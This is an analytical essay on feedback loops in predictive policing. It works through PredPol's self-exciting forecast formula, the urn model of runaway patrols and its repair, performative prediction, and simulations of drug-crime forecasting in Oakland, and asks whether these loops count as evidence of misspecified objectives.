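# Predictive policing feedback loops as evidence about misspecified objectives

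## How crime forecasts use police records, and the claim being tested

Predictive policing is the use of statistical forecasts to decide where police should patrol, or which people they should watch, warn or help. Jillian Snider writes in the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) that the term gained ground in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), began working with federal officials on forecasting crime from data. By 2017 about a third of large American police agencies were using predictive policing software, according to a federally funded report cited by the technology news outlet The Markup.

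Predictive policing tools are either place-based or person-based. Place-based tools predict where and when crime will be recorded, usually as small boxes on a map for each shift. Person-based tools score or rank people by their predicted risk of committing or suffering crime. Both rely largely on police data, as Richardson (2019) pointed out in *Alarming Bias in Predictive Policing*, and this dependence has made them a common example well outside criminology. Police go to the places identified in the forecast, and what they record there can become data for the next one. Critics argue that the tools target recorded crime, when people wanted less crime and fair policing.

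### What goes in and what comes out

The best documented place-based tool is PredPol, which academics at two California universities developed with the Los Angeles and Santa Cruz police. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, as The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) notes. It needs very little data. For a trial with the New York police it required the type of each past crime, its date and time, and its coordinates, according to documents that the Brennan Center (2021), a legal policy institute, collected. (The New York police had told the company that vendors could, and probably should, add outside data such as the census.)

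*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how three LAPD divisions used crime forecasts. Software on the police server sent new crime reports to the company's machines every hour. At 4 a.m. the program scored every 150-by-150-metre box, about the size of a city block, and mapped the top twenty. Commanders handed out printed maps at roll call. Officers were to use whatever time they had free to "get in the box", where they chose their own tactics. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that recorded patrols averaged only about 20 minutes in Plainfield, New Jersey, where the company issued 80 predictions a day.

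Person-based tools identify individuals. Chicago's police built one called the Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. The Markup reported that the inputs included how often a person had been shot or assaulted, arrests for violence or drugs, and gang membership. It also reported that the department said the scores helped it choose whom to warn or offer aid.

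### One box, one day

PredPol's published formula comes from seismology, where the same kind of model forecasts aftershocks. For box $n$ at time $t$ it reads

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

The score $\lambda_n(t)$ is the predicted rate of new incidents in the box, in incidents per day. The background rate $\mu_n$ reflects how much crime the box has had over the past 365 days. Each $t_n^i$ is the time of one past incident there. On average, an incident sets off $\theta$ follow-on crimes, and $\omega$ is how fast that effect fades, with a mean delay of $1/\omega$ days. The second term is based on the idea that burglars and car thieves often strike again soon, close to where they last succeeded. As long as $\theta$ is below 1, each burst of follow-on crimes dies out.

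As an invented example, suppose a box has $\mu = 0.010$ (between three and four background incidents a year), $\theta = 0.2$ and $\omega = 0.1$. At 4 a.m. on Monday, its record shows a burglary two days earlier and a car theft ten days earlier. The burglary contributes $0.02 \times e^{-0.2} = 0.0164$ and the theft $0.02 \times e^{-1} = 0.0074$. Adding these to $\mu$ gives a score of 0.0337, or roughly one chance in thirty of an incident in the next day. If the division has 1,500 boxes and the twentieth-highest score is 0.030, the box makes the list. Without the burglary, it would have scored 0.0174 and been left off.

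At 4 p.m. an officer with some free time drives over. If police record no new incidents, Tuesday's score is 0.0315, slightly lower because the old incidents are a day older. If the officer instead notices a car with a smashed window and records a theft, that record adds $0.02 \times e^{-0.05} = 0.0190$, which raises the score to 0.0505 and moves the box up Tuesday's list.

Each incident also has a slower effect on the forecast. Every night the program re-estimates $\mu$, $\theta$ and $\omega$ from the past year of records. To do this, it calculates the probability that each incident was a background event or an aftershock of an earlier one. With the numbers above, the smashed window has a 31% probability of being a background event, 48% of being an aftershock of the burglary and 21% of being an aftershock of the theft. Only the background share counts toward $\mu$. Spread over 365 days, it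 adds less than 0.001 to $\mu$, but it remains for a year, long after the aftershock term has faded.

The calculation would have been the same if the car's owner had phoned the police. The formula has no term for how police learned of an incident or how long they spent looking, so a patrol that finds nothing has the same effect on the forecast as no patrol. The formula also leaves out deterrence. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that a run of aftershocks may end because police interrupted it, and that the model does not account for this.

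### What a police record is a record of

A reported incident is a crime record that begins with a victim or witness contacting the police. A discovered incident is one that begins with an officer noticing an offence or going looking for one. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), Brantingham, an anthropologist and co-founder of PredPol, lists four ways police learn of a burglary: someone calls, an officer sees a sign such as a forced door, an officer catches the burglar in the act, or a traffic or street stop turns up stolen goods. The call produces a reported incident, and the other three produce discovered ones.

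Victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach police files, and police at the scene report about 6%, according to figures quoted in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). These shares depend heavily on the offence. People involved in a drug sale have little reason to call the police, and Brantingham accepts that records of such crimes come mainly from police discovery, while records of most property crime come mainly from public reports.

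Most crime reports never lead to an arrest. In 2025, American police cleared 17.4% of reported property crimes and 47.4% of violent ones by arrest or "exceptional means" (cases where they identified an offender but could not make an arrest), according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). A tool trained on arrests would therefore miss most of the burglaries that a tool trained on crime reports includes, and would depend much more on what police chose to do.

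Police records also omit crimes that never come to police attention. The US government estimates these by asking a large sample of households about crimes they have experienced. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations were reported to police. Among property crimes, the share was 75% for vehicle theft, 41% for burglary and 25% for other theft. The survey is also an imperfect measure. For 2024, the older questionnaire gives 13.1 million property victimizations, while a redesigned one, covered in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026), gives 18.4 million.

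Under-reporting distorts a ranking of boxes mainly when it is uneven. If every neighbourhood reported 40% of its burglaries, the order would be much the same. But the share varies with trust in the police, ease of reporting, the intensity of policing and how clerks classify offences. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) lists all four as influences on where official data place crime. The direction of the error is not obvious. Brantingham cites survey evidence that white Americans leave more crime unreported than Black and Latino Americans do, which on its own would push forecasts towards minority neighbourhoods even if officers discovered no crimes themselves.

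### Arrests or crime reports?

In the popular account, predictive policing tools use arrest data. The University of Texas at Austin's *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing*, which draws on sociologist Sarah Brayne's work, describes an algorithm that recommends more patrols where police have made the most arrests, and those patrols then lead to more arrests.

PredPol's makers reject this as a description of their product. "The data we use in predictions are reported crimes," Brantingham told the trade publication MeriTalk, which added that the company used no drug arrest data because drug arrests depend too much on police discretion. PredPol (2019) went further, saying in a blog post that its information came directly from victims. The Los Angeles trials are consistent with this account, since they covered only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. HunchLab, a competing product, left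 out drug crime and prostitution for the same reason.

The makers' account is incomplete, though. Upturn, a research group that surveyed these systems, listed drug crime among the types PredPol predicted, and *PredPol Inc*, a company profile on a police trade site, also mentions "drug incidents". The term "reported crime" is ambiguous too. The FBI uses "reported crimes" for those that police agencies report to it, however the police first learned of them, so a database of reported crimes in that sense can include many that police discovered themselves. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, take PredPol's data to include both crimes reported to police and crimes police discovered, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still teaches the case that way. Outsiders have had trouble settling the question because, according to Upturn's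 *Predictive Policing Systems*, almost no vendor specifies which historical data it uses.

Kristian Lum, a statistician who simulated PredPol's algorithm on Oakland drug records with William Isaac, thinks the dispute misses the point. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that arrests, citizens' reports and any mixture of the two all reflect uneven documentation of crime. That is right about bias but less clearly right about feedback. A forecast can reproduce the skew in residents' calls every day without increasing it. The skew grows only if the patrols themselves change what gets recorded.

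### The four links

A feedback loop of the kind critics describe needs four things to be true:

1. The forecast changes where police go, or whom they attend to.
2. Their attendance changes what enters the records.
3. Those records enter the next forecast.
4. Over repeated rounds, the records drift away from actual crime.

HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) describes the full feedback loop. Heavily patrolled places are over-represented in police data, so the algorithm sends more police there, they observe more crime, and their observations are added to the data. Real evidence usually covers only part of this loop. Even the seemingly simple step of officers following the map is hard for outsiders to verify. For The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), reporters obtained a large body of PredPol's predictions but still could not tell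 whether officers had spent their free patrol time in the areas it flagged.

PredPol and its critics disagree mostly about the second link. It is plausible for drug possession, where more officers can almost automatically mean more records, but much weaker for car theft, because owners will call the police wherever the patrols are. The third link holds by design in a system like the Los Angeles one, but only for offences on the list of target crimes. A drug arrest in a burglary box does not affect the forecast if the software does not use drug records. Detecting drift requires several rounds of data and some measure of crime that does not come from the police. In the extreme case, a runaway, nearly all police end up in one area whatever the true difference in crime. Ensign and colleagues derive this result from a simple model of coloured balls in an urn.

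### The claim, and four readings of it

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about, such as arrests for crime. Objective misspecification means giving a system a goal or training target that differs from what its makers or users want. The claim being tested is that a system told to pursue a proxy will drift from the real goal. This is closely related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. If predictive policing is an example, recorded crime is the proxy, less crime and fair policing are the goal, and the feedback loop causes the system to drift from that goal.

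It may be an instance. But at least four different failures could lie behind the same lopsided map, and they call for different repairs.

One reading is that the system has the wrong target. Ensign and colleagues observe that PredPol predicts where incidents will be reported or discovered, not where crime will happen, because its only data are reported and discovered incidents. Forecasting crime is also different from preventing it, and although PredPol called deterrence its "ultimate goal", its formula does not reward prevention. On this reading, the solution is to give the system something better to predict.

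In selective observation, the fault is in the sampling, because the system learns only from the places or people that its own decisions caused someone to look at. Ensign and colleagues make the deliberately generous assumption that officers discover crime at exactly the true rate wherever they go. Their model still goes wrong because an area without a patrol contributes no discoveries. Their fix discards some of the records from heavily patrolled areas and does not change the target.

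The forecast may also change the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. If patrols deter burglars, a correct forecast will look wrong. Mohler and colleagues expected this and report a sign of it in the LAPD's Southwest division, where the software's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes on days when officers did not have them and 3.9% on days when they did. Those percentages represent 46 and 38 crimes from nearly equal totals, and chance could easily produce that gap. Any such effect would counteract the supposed feedback loop, since deterrence reduces the number of crimes recorded in a patrolled box and lowers its next score.

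Finally, police under pressure to show good figures may distort them. Brantingham mentions "perverse incentives" for police to mislabel crimes or fail to record them. An officer who records a burglary as vandalism or trespassing removes it from the category of serious offences that the FBI counts, and from the burglary data that a forecast would use. People who invoke Goodhart's law usually have this kind of distortion in mind. It can happen without forecasting software, because police departments were judging themselves by recorded crime before anyone sold them forecasts.

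## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

A mathematical model can cover all four links of the loop at once, because its builder sets the true crime rates and can compare the records with them. The builder also assumes that each link holds, so we can use the model to work out what follows if the loop exists, but not whether a real police department has one. The best-known example is Ensign and colleagues' urn model.

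### One officer, two areas

The urn represents the crime records of a small precinct with one officer and two areas, A and B. It holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning a ball is drawn at random, the officer patrols the corresponding area, and the ball goes back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added; otherwise the urn stays the same. The share of red balls is therefore both the forecast for A and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

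In this version of the model, the public reports no crimes, so every record is an incident the officer discovered. The officer is honest and equally observant everywhere, so he or she finds a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ on a visit to A and $\lambda_B$ on a visit to B, where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the true crime rates.

Suppose both rates are 10%. If 70% of the balls are red, 70% of patrols go to A, and on average 70% of the new balls are red too, so nothing moves the split towards the correct 50%. Ensign and colleagues show that the red share settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with ten of each, the final split is typically within about 11 percentage points of even. If it starts with 609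 red and 379 black, the final red share is typically within about 1.5 points of the starting 61.6%. A longer record therefore keeps the split closer to its starting value, even when that value is wrong.

Now let A have a crime rate of 11% and B 10%. When the red share is $x$, the expected share of red among the new balls is

$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B}$$

which is greater than $x$ whenever A has more crime. From an even start it is 52.4%, and that happens to be A's correct share of all crime (11 parts in 21). But once the urn is 52.4% red, A also gets 52.4% of the patrols, and the new balls are then 54.8% red. The share passes the right answer and keeps climbing, because A's higher crime rate counts twice, once through more finds per visit and again through more visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the limit every patrol goes to the area with more crime, however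 small the difference. The officer has recorded every crime truthfully along the way.

### How long a runaway takes

The theorem describes a limit but gives no time scale. The estimates below, which are not in the paper, follow the urn's average path and leave out random variation.

On that path the number of red balls, $N_A$, grows in percentage terms $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$ times as fast as the number of black balls, $N_B$. With $a$ red and $b$ black balls at the start, this gives

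$$\frac{N_A}{a} = \left(\frac{N_B}{b}\right)^{\lambda_A/\lambda_B}$$

If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and the rates are 11% in A and 10% in B, A reaches a 90% share when $N_A = 9N_B$. This happens at $N_A = 10 \times 9^{11}$, or about $3.1 \times 10^{11}$ incidents in A alone, which would take nearly nine billion years at one patrol a day. After 10,000 days, a little over 27 years, A's share on the average path is only 59%, and chance in the early draws shifts individual runs by about as much as the trend does.

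A result from medical statistics supports the calculation. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, study the same urn and prove that $N_A$ divided by $N_B^{\lambda_A/\lambda_B}$ converges to a positive limit that varies randomly from run to run. The waiting time here is very sensitive to that limit, so one run could easily take a hundred times as long as another. Even the fast runs take tens of millions of years. The 10%-against-11% result is correct as a theorem, but it can't be used to predict what any department would observe.

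The shares of balls in the urn shift faster when incident rates differ more between areas or are higher overall. For two areas of Oakland, Ensign and colleagues use estimated drug incidents of 3.69 and 2.82 a day, with 609 and 379 past records as the starting balls. If every ball stays in the urn, the first area's share rises on the average path from 61.6% to about 70% after 1,000 days. In their simulations, however, each ball has a 1% chance of being removed each day, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. With removal, the share reaches about 94%, because the urn shrinks from 988 balls to about 360 and each day's new records carry more weight. Ensign and colleagues report similar results with and without removal. This is correct for the long-run outcome, but after 1,000 days the average paths still differ by about 24 points.

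Forgetting also makes the loop harder to escape. If the last black ball vanishes, no draw can ever send the officer to B again.

The paper's other Oakland comparison starts with 609 records in one area and 7 in the other. The busier area holds 99% of the balls before the first patrol, so nearly all of the final imbalance comes from the old records, and the loop merely fails to correct it.

### Adding victims' reports

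Real systems also use reported incidents, and these arrive from both areas whichever one the officer visits. Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight $w_d$ and reported incidents a weight $w_r$, with the two adding up to 1. They assume that both kinds of record track the true crime rate. The urn then settles where the red share of new balls equals the red share already there:

$$w_d(\lambda_A - \lambda_B)\,x(1-x) + w_r\left[\lambda_A - (\lambda_A + \lambda_B)x\right] = 0$$

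The $w_d$ term is the feedback, which always pushes towards the area with more crime. The $w_r$ term pulls the share back to the correct value, $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$. (The closed-form solution printed in the paper applies when B is the area with more crime. When A has more, the other root of the quadratic is the right one.)

With equal weights and the Oakland rates, the equation becomes $0.87x^2 + 5.64x - 3.69 = 0$, so $x = 0.599$. The busier area gets 59.9% of the police when its share of crime is 56.7%. For the second pair of areas, with 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, the answer is 65.9% against a correct 61.0%. Solving the same equation for other weights gives the following long-run shares of police for the area with more crime:

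| Weight on victims' reports | Rates 11% and 10% | 3.69 and 2.82 a day | 3.69 and 2.36 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 91.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 62.4% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 100% (correct share) | 52.4% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Any steady flow of reports prevents runaway feedback in the strict sense, since some police always go to the quieter area. With equal weights, an overshoot of one to five points remains. Ensign and colleagues nevertheless write that PredPol "seems to remain susceptible to runaway feedback" even with many reported incidents. For the urn model, at least, "runaway" is the wrong word for that case, because the feedback amplifies a difference only up to a point.

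The amount of amplification depends on the offence. If police discovered about 6 incidents for every 80 that victims and witnesses report, as in the national figures quoted earlier, the first Oakland area would settle at 57.2%, half a percentage point too high. Drug offences belong near the top of the table and burglary near the bottom.

These results depend on the model's assumptions that residents report crime at the same rate in both areas and that patrols don't change their willingness to call. If people in B reported half as many of their crimes as people in A, the reports would steadily shift the urn towards a wrong estimate of each area's share of crime.

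### The repair

The urn goes wrong because area A contributes new balls at the rate $x\lambda_A$, which mixes up how much crime there is with how often the officer looks. Ensign and colleagues fix this by changing what enters the urn. When the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the second ball's colour differs from that of the patrolled area. An incident in A now survives with probability $1-x$, and one in B with probability $x$. The expected additions per day become

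$$\text{A: } x(1-x)\lambda_A \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-x)x\lambda_B$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ is the same for both, so new balls arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A$ to $\lambda_B$ whatever the urn contains, and the red share moves toward the correct value.

If the urn is 90% red but areas A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, then in 1,000 days the officer makes about 900 visits to A and finds about 90 crimes, and makes about 100 visits to B and finds about 10. The filter keeps a tenth of the crimes from A and nine-tenths of those from B, which leaves about nine from each. It discards the other 82 records, and it discards a larger share when patrols are more lopsided, so the urn updates more slowly.

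Survey statisticians solve the same problem without discarding any data. When some people are more likely than others to be sampled, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, weights each answer by one over that person's chance of selection. Here, dividing 90 by 0.9 and 10 by 0.1 gives 100 for each area. Ensign and colleagues present their filter as a version of this method that drops records at random instead of reweighting them. A department with a patrol log could divide the incidents found in each area by the number of visits there. May and Flournoy prove that in the urn without forgetting, both colours continue to be drawn indefinitely, even as one colour's share falls to zero, so the incidents found per visit still converge to the true rates. The urn goes wrong because it counts incidents without accounting for visits.

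Reported incidents don't need to be filtered. If they are added directly and only discovered incidents go through the second draw, each area's additions equal its crime rate times the same factor, $w_d x(1-x) + w_r$. Ensign and colleagues also scale up the reports from the unvisited area, which this calculation does not seem to require.

The filter works on the inputs, so a department could apply it to commercial software without seeing the code. But it requires patrols to be assigned by something like a weighted coin toss, with a known, non-zero chance for every area. In the Los Angeles trials the program mapped the top twenty boxes, so the other boxes had no chance of a directed patrol and there was nothing to reweight. The second-draw rule also depends on having exactly two areas. With hundreds of areas, each with a small chance $p$ of a visit, it would keep a fraction $1-p$ of the discovered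 incidents, or nearly all of them. Weighting by $1/p$ would still be correct on average, but a single incident found in a rarely visited box would get a very large weight. Ensign and colleagues expect the method to extend to many areas but warn of technical difficulties with such small probabilities.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" also names limits of the model as a whole. The model uses only incident counts, while real systems may use demographic or other data, and it treats all crime as one type. The most serious limit is the assumption that the rate at which police discover incidents follows the crime rate. Without that assumption, according to the paper, the runaway problem remains but the solutions "might not continue to work". For example, if two areas have equal crime but officers stop and search twice as readily in A, the repaired urn converges on giving A two-thirds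 of the police. The model also leaves out deterrence, so patrols never change its crime rates.

### Is an even match the right goal?

The word "correct" in the table depends on a chosen definition of effective policing. Ensign and colleagues define it as giving each area the same percentage of the police as it has of the crime. They argue in a footnote that if there are exactly enough officers to stop all crime, this allocation stops all of it. Few departments are in that position, and the argument gives little support for using the allocation in a department that has too few officers or that weighs the burden of being policed.

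The urn's runaway behaviour is desirable under a different goal. May and Flournoy study the urn as a design for clinical trials, where the two colours are treatments and each new ball marks a patient who did well. The design is meant to send nearly all patients to the better treatment, and they call it optimal because it does. *Multi-color Randomly Reinforced Urn for Adaptive Designs* (2008) reports that with more than two treatments, the best one's share still tends to 100%. A police chief who wanted only the most finds per patrol would likewise have no objection to the runaway except its slowness.

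*Decision making with limited feedback* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) aims to minimise uncaught crimes, assuming that each officer can catch one crime a day. In its example, three areas have 2, 1 and 4 crimes, and the department sends them 1, 3 and 0 officers respectively. Two officers each catch a crime, two are idle, and five crimes go uncaught. The department can't observe the uncaught crimes, but it can count its idle officers. When crimes outnumber officers, the number of uncaught crimes equals the number of idle officers plus the shortfall of officers (here 7 − 4 = 3). The shortfall doesn't depend on where officers are sent, so minimising idle officers also minimises uncaught crimes. The paper uses this result to adapt an existing learning algorithm. Over time, the algorithm's average daily excess of uncaught crimes over the best fixed deployment shrinks towards zero.

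But sending all four officers to the third area would also leave nobody idle, so by that measure no deployment would be better that day. The paper acknowledges that learning each area's crime rate is a different and more modest goal, and that PredPol is designed to pursue that goal.

### When retraining settles

The urn is one case of a wider problem, in which a forecast changes the data that will later train and test it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a general form, and they list crime forecasts that steer police among their examples. Write $\theta$ for the settings of a predictive model, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once people act on that model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's error, or loss, on a data point $z$. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

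$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. Checking stability requires only the data at hand, while checking optimality would require knowing what data every other model would have produced.

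Perdomo and colleagues then analyse what happens if an organisation keeps retraining on the latest data. The result depends on how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount ($\varepsilon$), how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss ($\beta$), and how sharply the loss curves around its minimum ($\gamma$). If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 1 for ever.

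In their biased coin example, repeated retraining does settle. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, retraining from $\theta = 0$ gives 0.1, then 0.12, then 0.124, and converges to 0.125. At $\theta = 0.125$, the model predicts a 62.5% chance of heads when $X$ is +1, which matches the true probability.

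Yet the optimal setting is about 0.167. At that setting, the forecast is 66.7% when the true probability is 63.3%, but the average squared error is still slightly lower because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin's outcome more predictable. In *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this *steering*, as opposed to learning, which reduces error by describing the world better.

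### Stable forecasts that are wrong

The urn model fits this framework with one change. The basic theory has no memory, meaning that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. To match this, suppose the department discards its old records and refits each forecast to a large batch of new ones. If $x$ is the share of patrols sent to A, the next forecast is the fraction given earlier for the new balls, and each round multiplies the odds in favour of A by $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$. With rates of 11% and 10%, A's share rises from 50% to over 90% in 24 rounds. With full memory, the same rise took about $3 \times 10^{11}$ incidents. How dangerous a loop is in practice therefore depends on how much old data the system keeps.

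In this version, two forecasts are stable, one sending all patrols to A and the other sending all patrols to B. The second is stable even though B has less crime, because only B produces records and none of them contradict the forecast. A single patrol in A would be enough to start undoing this forecast. If the crime rates are equal, every possible split is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data seen there do not refute the model. Minimizing performative risk does not rule out the second forecast either. A forecast that sends every patrol to one area predicts the location of every record without error, so both extremes have the lowest possible risk.

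When the model also includes victims' reports, with equal weights and the first pair of Oakland rates, any starting forecast soon converges to 59.9%, the only stable forecast. Each refit removes about two-thirds of the remaining distance to that figure, which is still three points off the true value.

Perdomo and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that the bound on this distance is often too large to be useful, and they construct a case where the only stable model is the worst one available. In a simple version of it, the data respond to the model as $z = 0.75\theta$ and the loss is $-\theta z + \tfrac12\theta^2$. Each round of retraining cuts $\theta$ by a quarter, so $\theta$ converges to zero. The performative risk is $-0.25\theta^2$, which is highest at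 zero, so each round fits the model to its latest data but makes it perform worse.

More recent work has made stability easier to achieve but no more valuable. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop the earlier restrictions on how the data may respond to forecasts. They let the forecaster choose at random among the models trained so far, and prove that this mixture becomes stable if the training method has "no regret", meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. They conclude that common methods such as gradient descent prevent "runaway feedback loops", by which they mean models that need endless updating. A forecast that sends all police to one area needs no updating, so it counts as stable by their definition even though it is a runaway feedback loop in the urn model.

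In the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) warn against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under another name. The law fits borrowers who rearrange their finances to get a better score from a credit model. But when drivers all take the route forecast to be fastest, they congest it and make the forecast wrong without trying to manipulate anything. The officer in the urn model isn't gaming a measure either.

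### Accurate and harmful

A police department cannot guard against these feedback loops just by checking whether its forecasts keep coming true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an example from medicine. A hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best outlook, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The hospital now withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped, they die sooner, and the model's forecast that they would do badly appears more accurate than before.

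As a hypothetical example, suppose the two groups are equal in size, and 60% of slow-tumour patients and 50% of fast-tumour patients survive six months under the old policy. Suppose also that radiotherapy does nothing for the slow group, but that without it survival in the fast group drops to 30%. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. Under the new policy, the AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65, while 20 more of every 100 fast-tumour patients die within six months.

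van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this happens for a whole class of models. If a treatment helps everyone to some degree, and doctors who used to treat all patients now treat only those with a good forecast, the AUC cannot fall and the untreated group is worse off. The reverse also occurs. A model that directs effective treatment to high-risk patients who previously got none will lose accuracy because the patients it flags now do better, and a hospital that monitors only accuracy might withdraw it. The paper also considers calibration, which means that among patients given a 30% risk, 30% have the outcome. A model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

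These proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, a past policy of treating everyone or no one, and a single deployment without retraining. However, the 2023 preprint of the paper reports simulations in this setting in which harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects. As a remedy, van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly assigns some care-givers to use the model and others to work without it, and compares their patients' outcomes.

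The hospital case closely parallels policing, but its forecast changes who dies, and the death records are accurate. In the urn model, crime stays the same and the forecast changes only what police record. Scoring forecasts for accuracy afterward can't distinguish these cases. Forecasts could score well because patrols generate the records that confirm them, or badly because patrols prevented the predicted burglaries.

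## Simulations using data from real cities

Several research groups have run crime-forecasting software on a real city's records, simulating one day after another. These simulations use real incidents and locations instead of the urn model's invented crime rates, but they still require two assumptions. Nobody has a complete list of the crimes committed in any city, so each group must choose a stand-in for true crime. Each group must also decide what patrols would have found or prevented, since no officers are actually sent out.

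### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the best known of these simulations, on drug crime in Oakland, California. Some later accounts mistake the simulation for a deployment. Eticas Foundation's *Predictive Policing Oakland, California*, for example, says the city's police adopted the algorithm in 2015, but Lum's summary for HRDAG discusses what would have happened "if this algorithm actually had been used".

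Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because it has a measure that doesn't depend on where police patrol. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health asks Americans about their own drug use. Lum and Isaac combined its 2011 answers with a synthetic population, an invented set of residents whose make-up matches census data for Oakland, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. According to Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, the squares were 150 metres across, the same size as PredPol's boxes.

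Estimated drug use was spread across the whole city and varied mostly with population density. In police records, however, two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published formula on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

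In this first run the forecasts don't affect the records, so there is no feedback yet, and the twofold gap comes from a skew already in the records. Lum and Isaac write that the model "reinforces" the bias, but this run can't establish that. They compare the flagged squares with estimated drug use but not with where Oakland's officers were already spending their time, so we can't tell whether the software would have done worse than existing practice.

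In the second run, each time the software flagged a square, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes observed there by 20% and added the extra records to the data used for later forecasts. They tracked the ratio of the predicted crime rate in flagged squares to the rate in the others. This ratio diverged from its values in the first run as the algorithm assigned a growing share of the city's predicted crime to squares it was already flagging.

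As the 2016 article describes the simulation, its feedback is limited and does not run away. PredPol's score for a square is close to a weighted sum of the square's past records, so 20% more records can raise the score by only about 20%, although re-estimating the aftershock settings on the data with the added records could change this somewhat. Unflagged squares also keep all their real records, whereas an unvisited area in an urn model fed only by discovered incidents gets no new ones.

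Isaac's dissertation words the rule differently from the article, as a 20% chance of discovering additional crimes in a flagged square on a given day. Taken literally, this would add around 73 invented records a year to a square flagged every day, even if no crime had happened there, and the loop would be far stronger. The article's version is more precise. The 20% is an assumption in both versions. Lum and Isaac argue plausibly that officers under pressure to be productive will look for more arrests wherever they patrol, but they did not measure this in Oakland.

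### Objections to the Oakland study

PredPol responded that it did not forecast drug crime. The company told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that drug offences "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". Lum and Isaac were making a similar argument. In the FAQs that HRDAG published, they reply that they chose drug crime because health surveys provide a check on it, and that their argument applies to any uncorrected police records. They also note that the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, had just launched a forecasting contest that included drug crime. Isaac later cited an email in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict.

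The reply is convincing for the first run, because almost any method that learns from skewed records will repeat the skew. It is less convincing for the second run, because extra patrols that find 20% more drug possession would struggle to find 20% more stolen cars.

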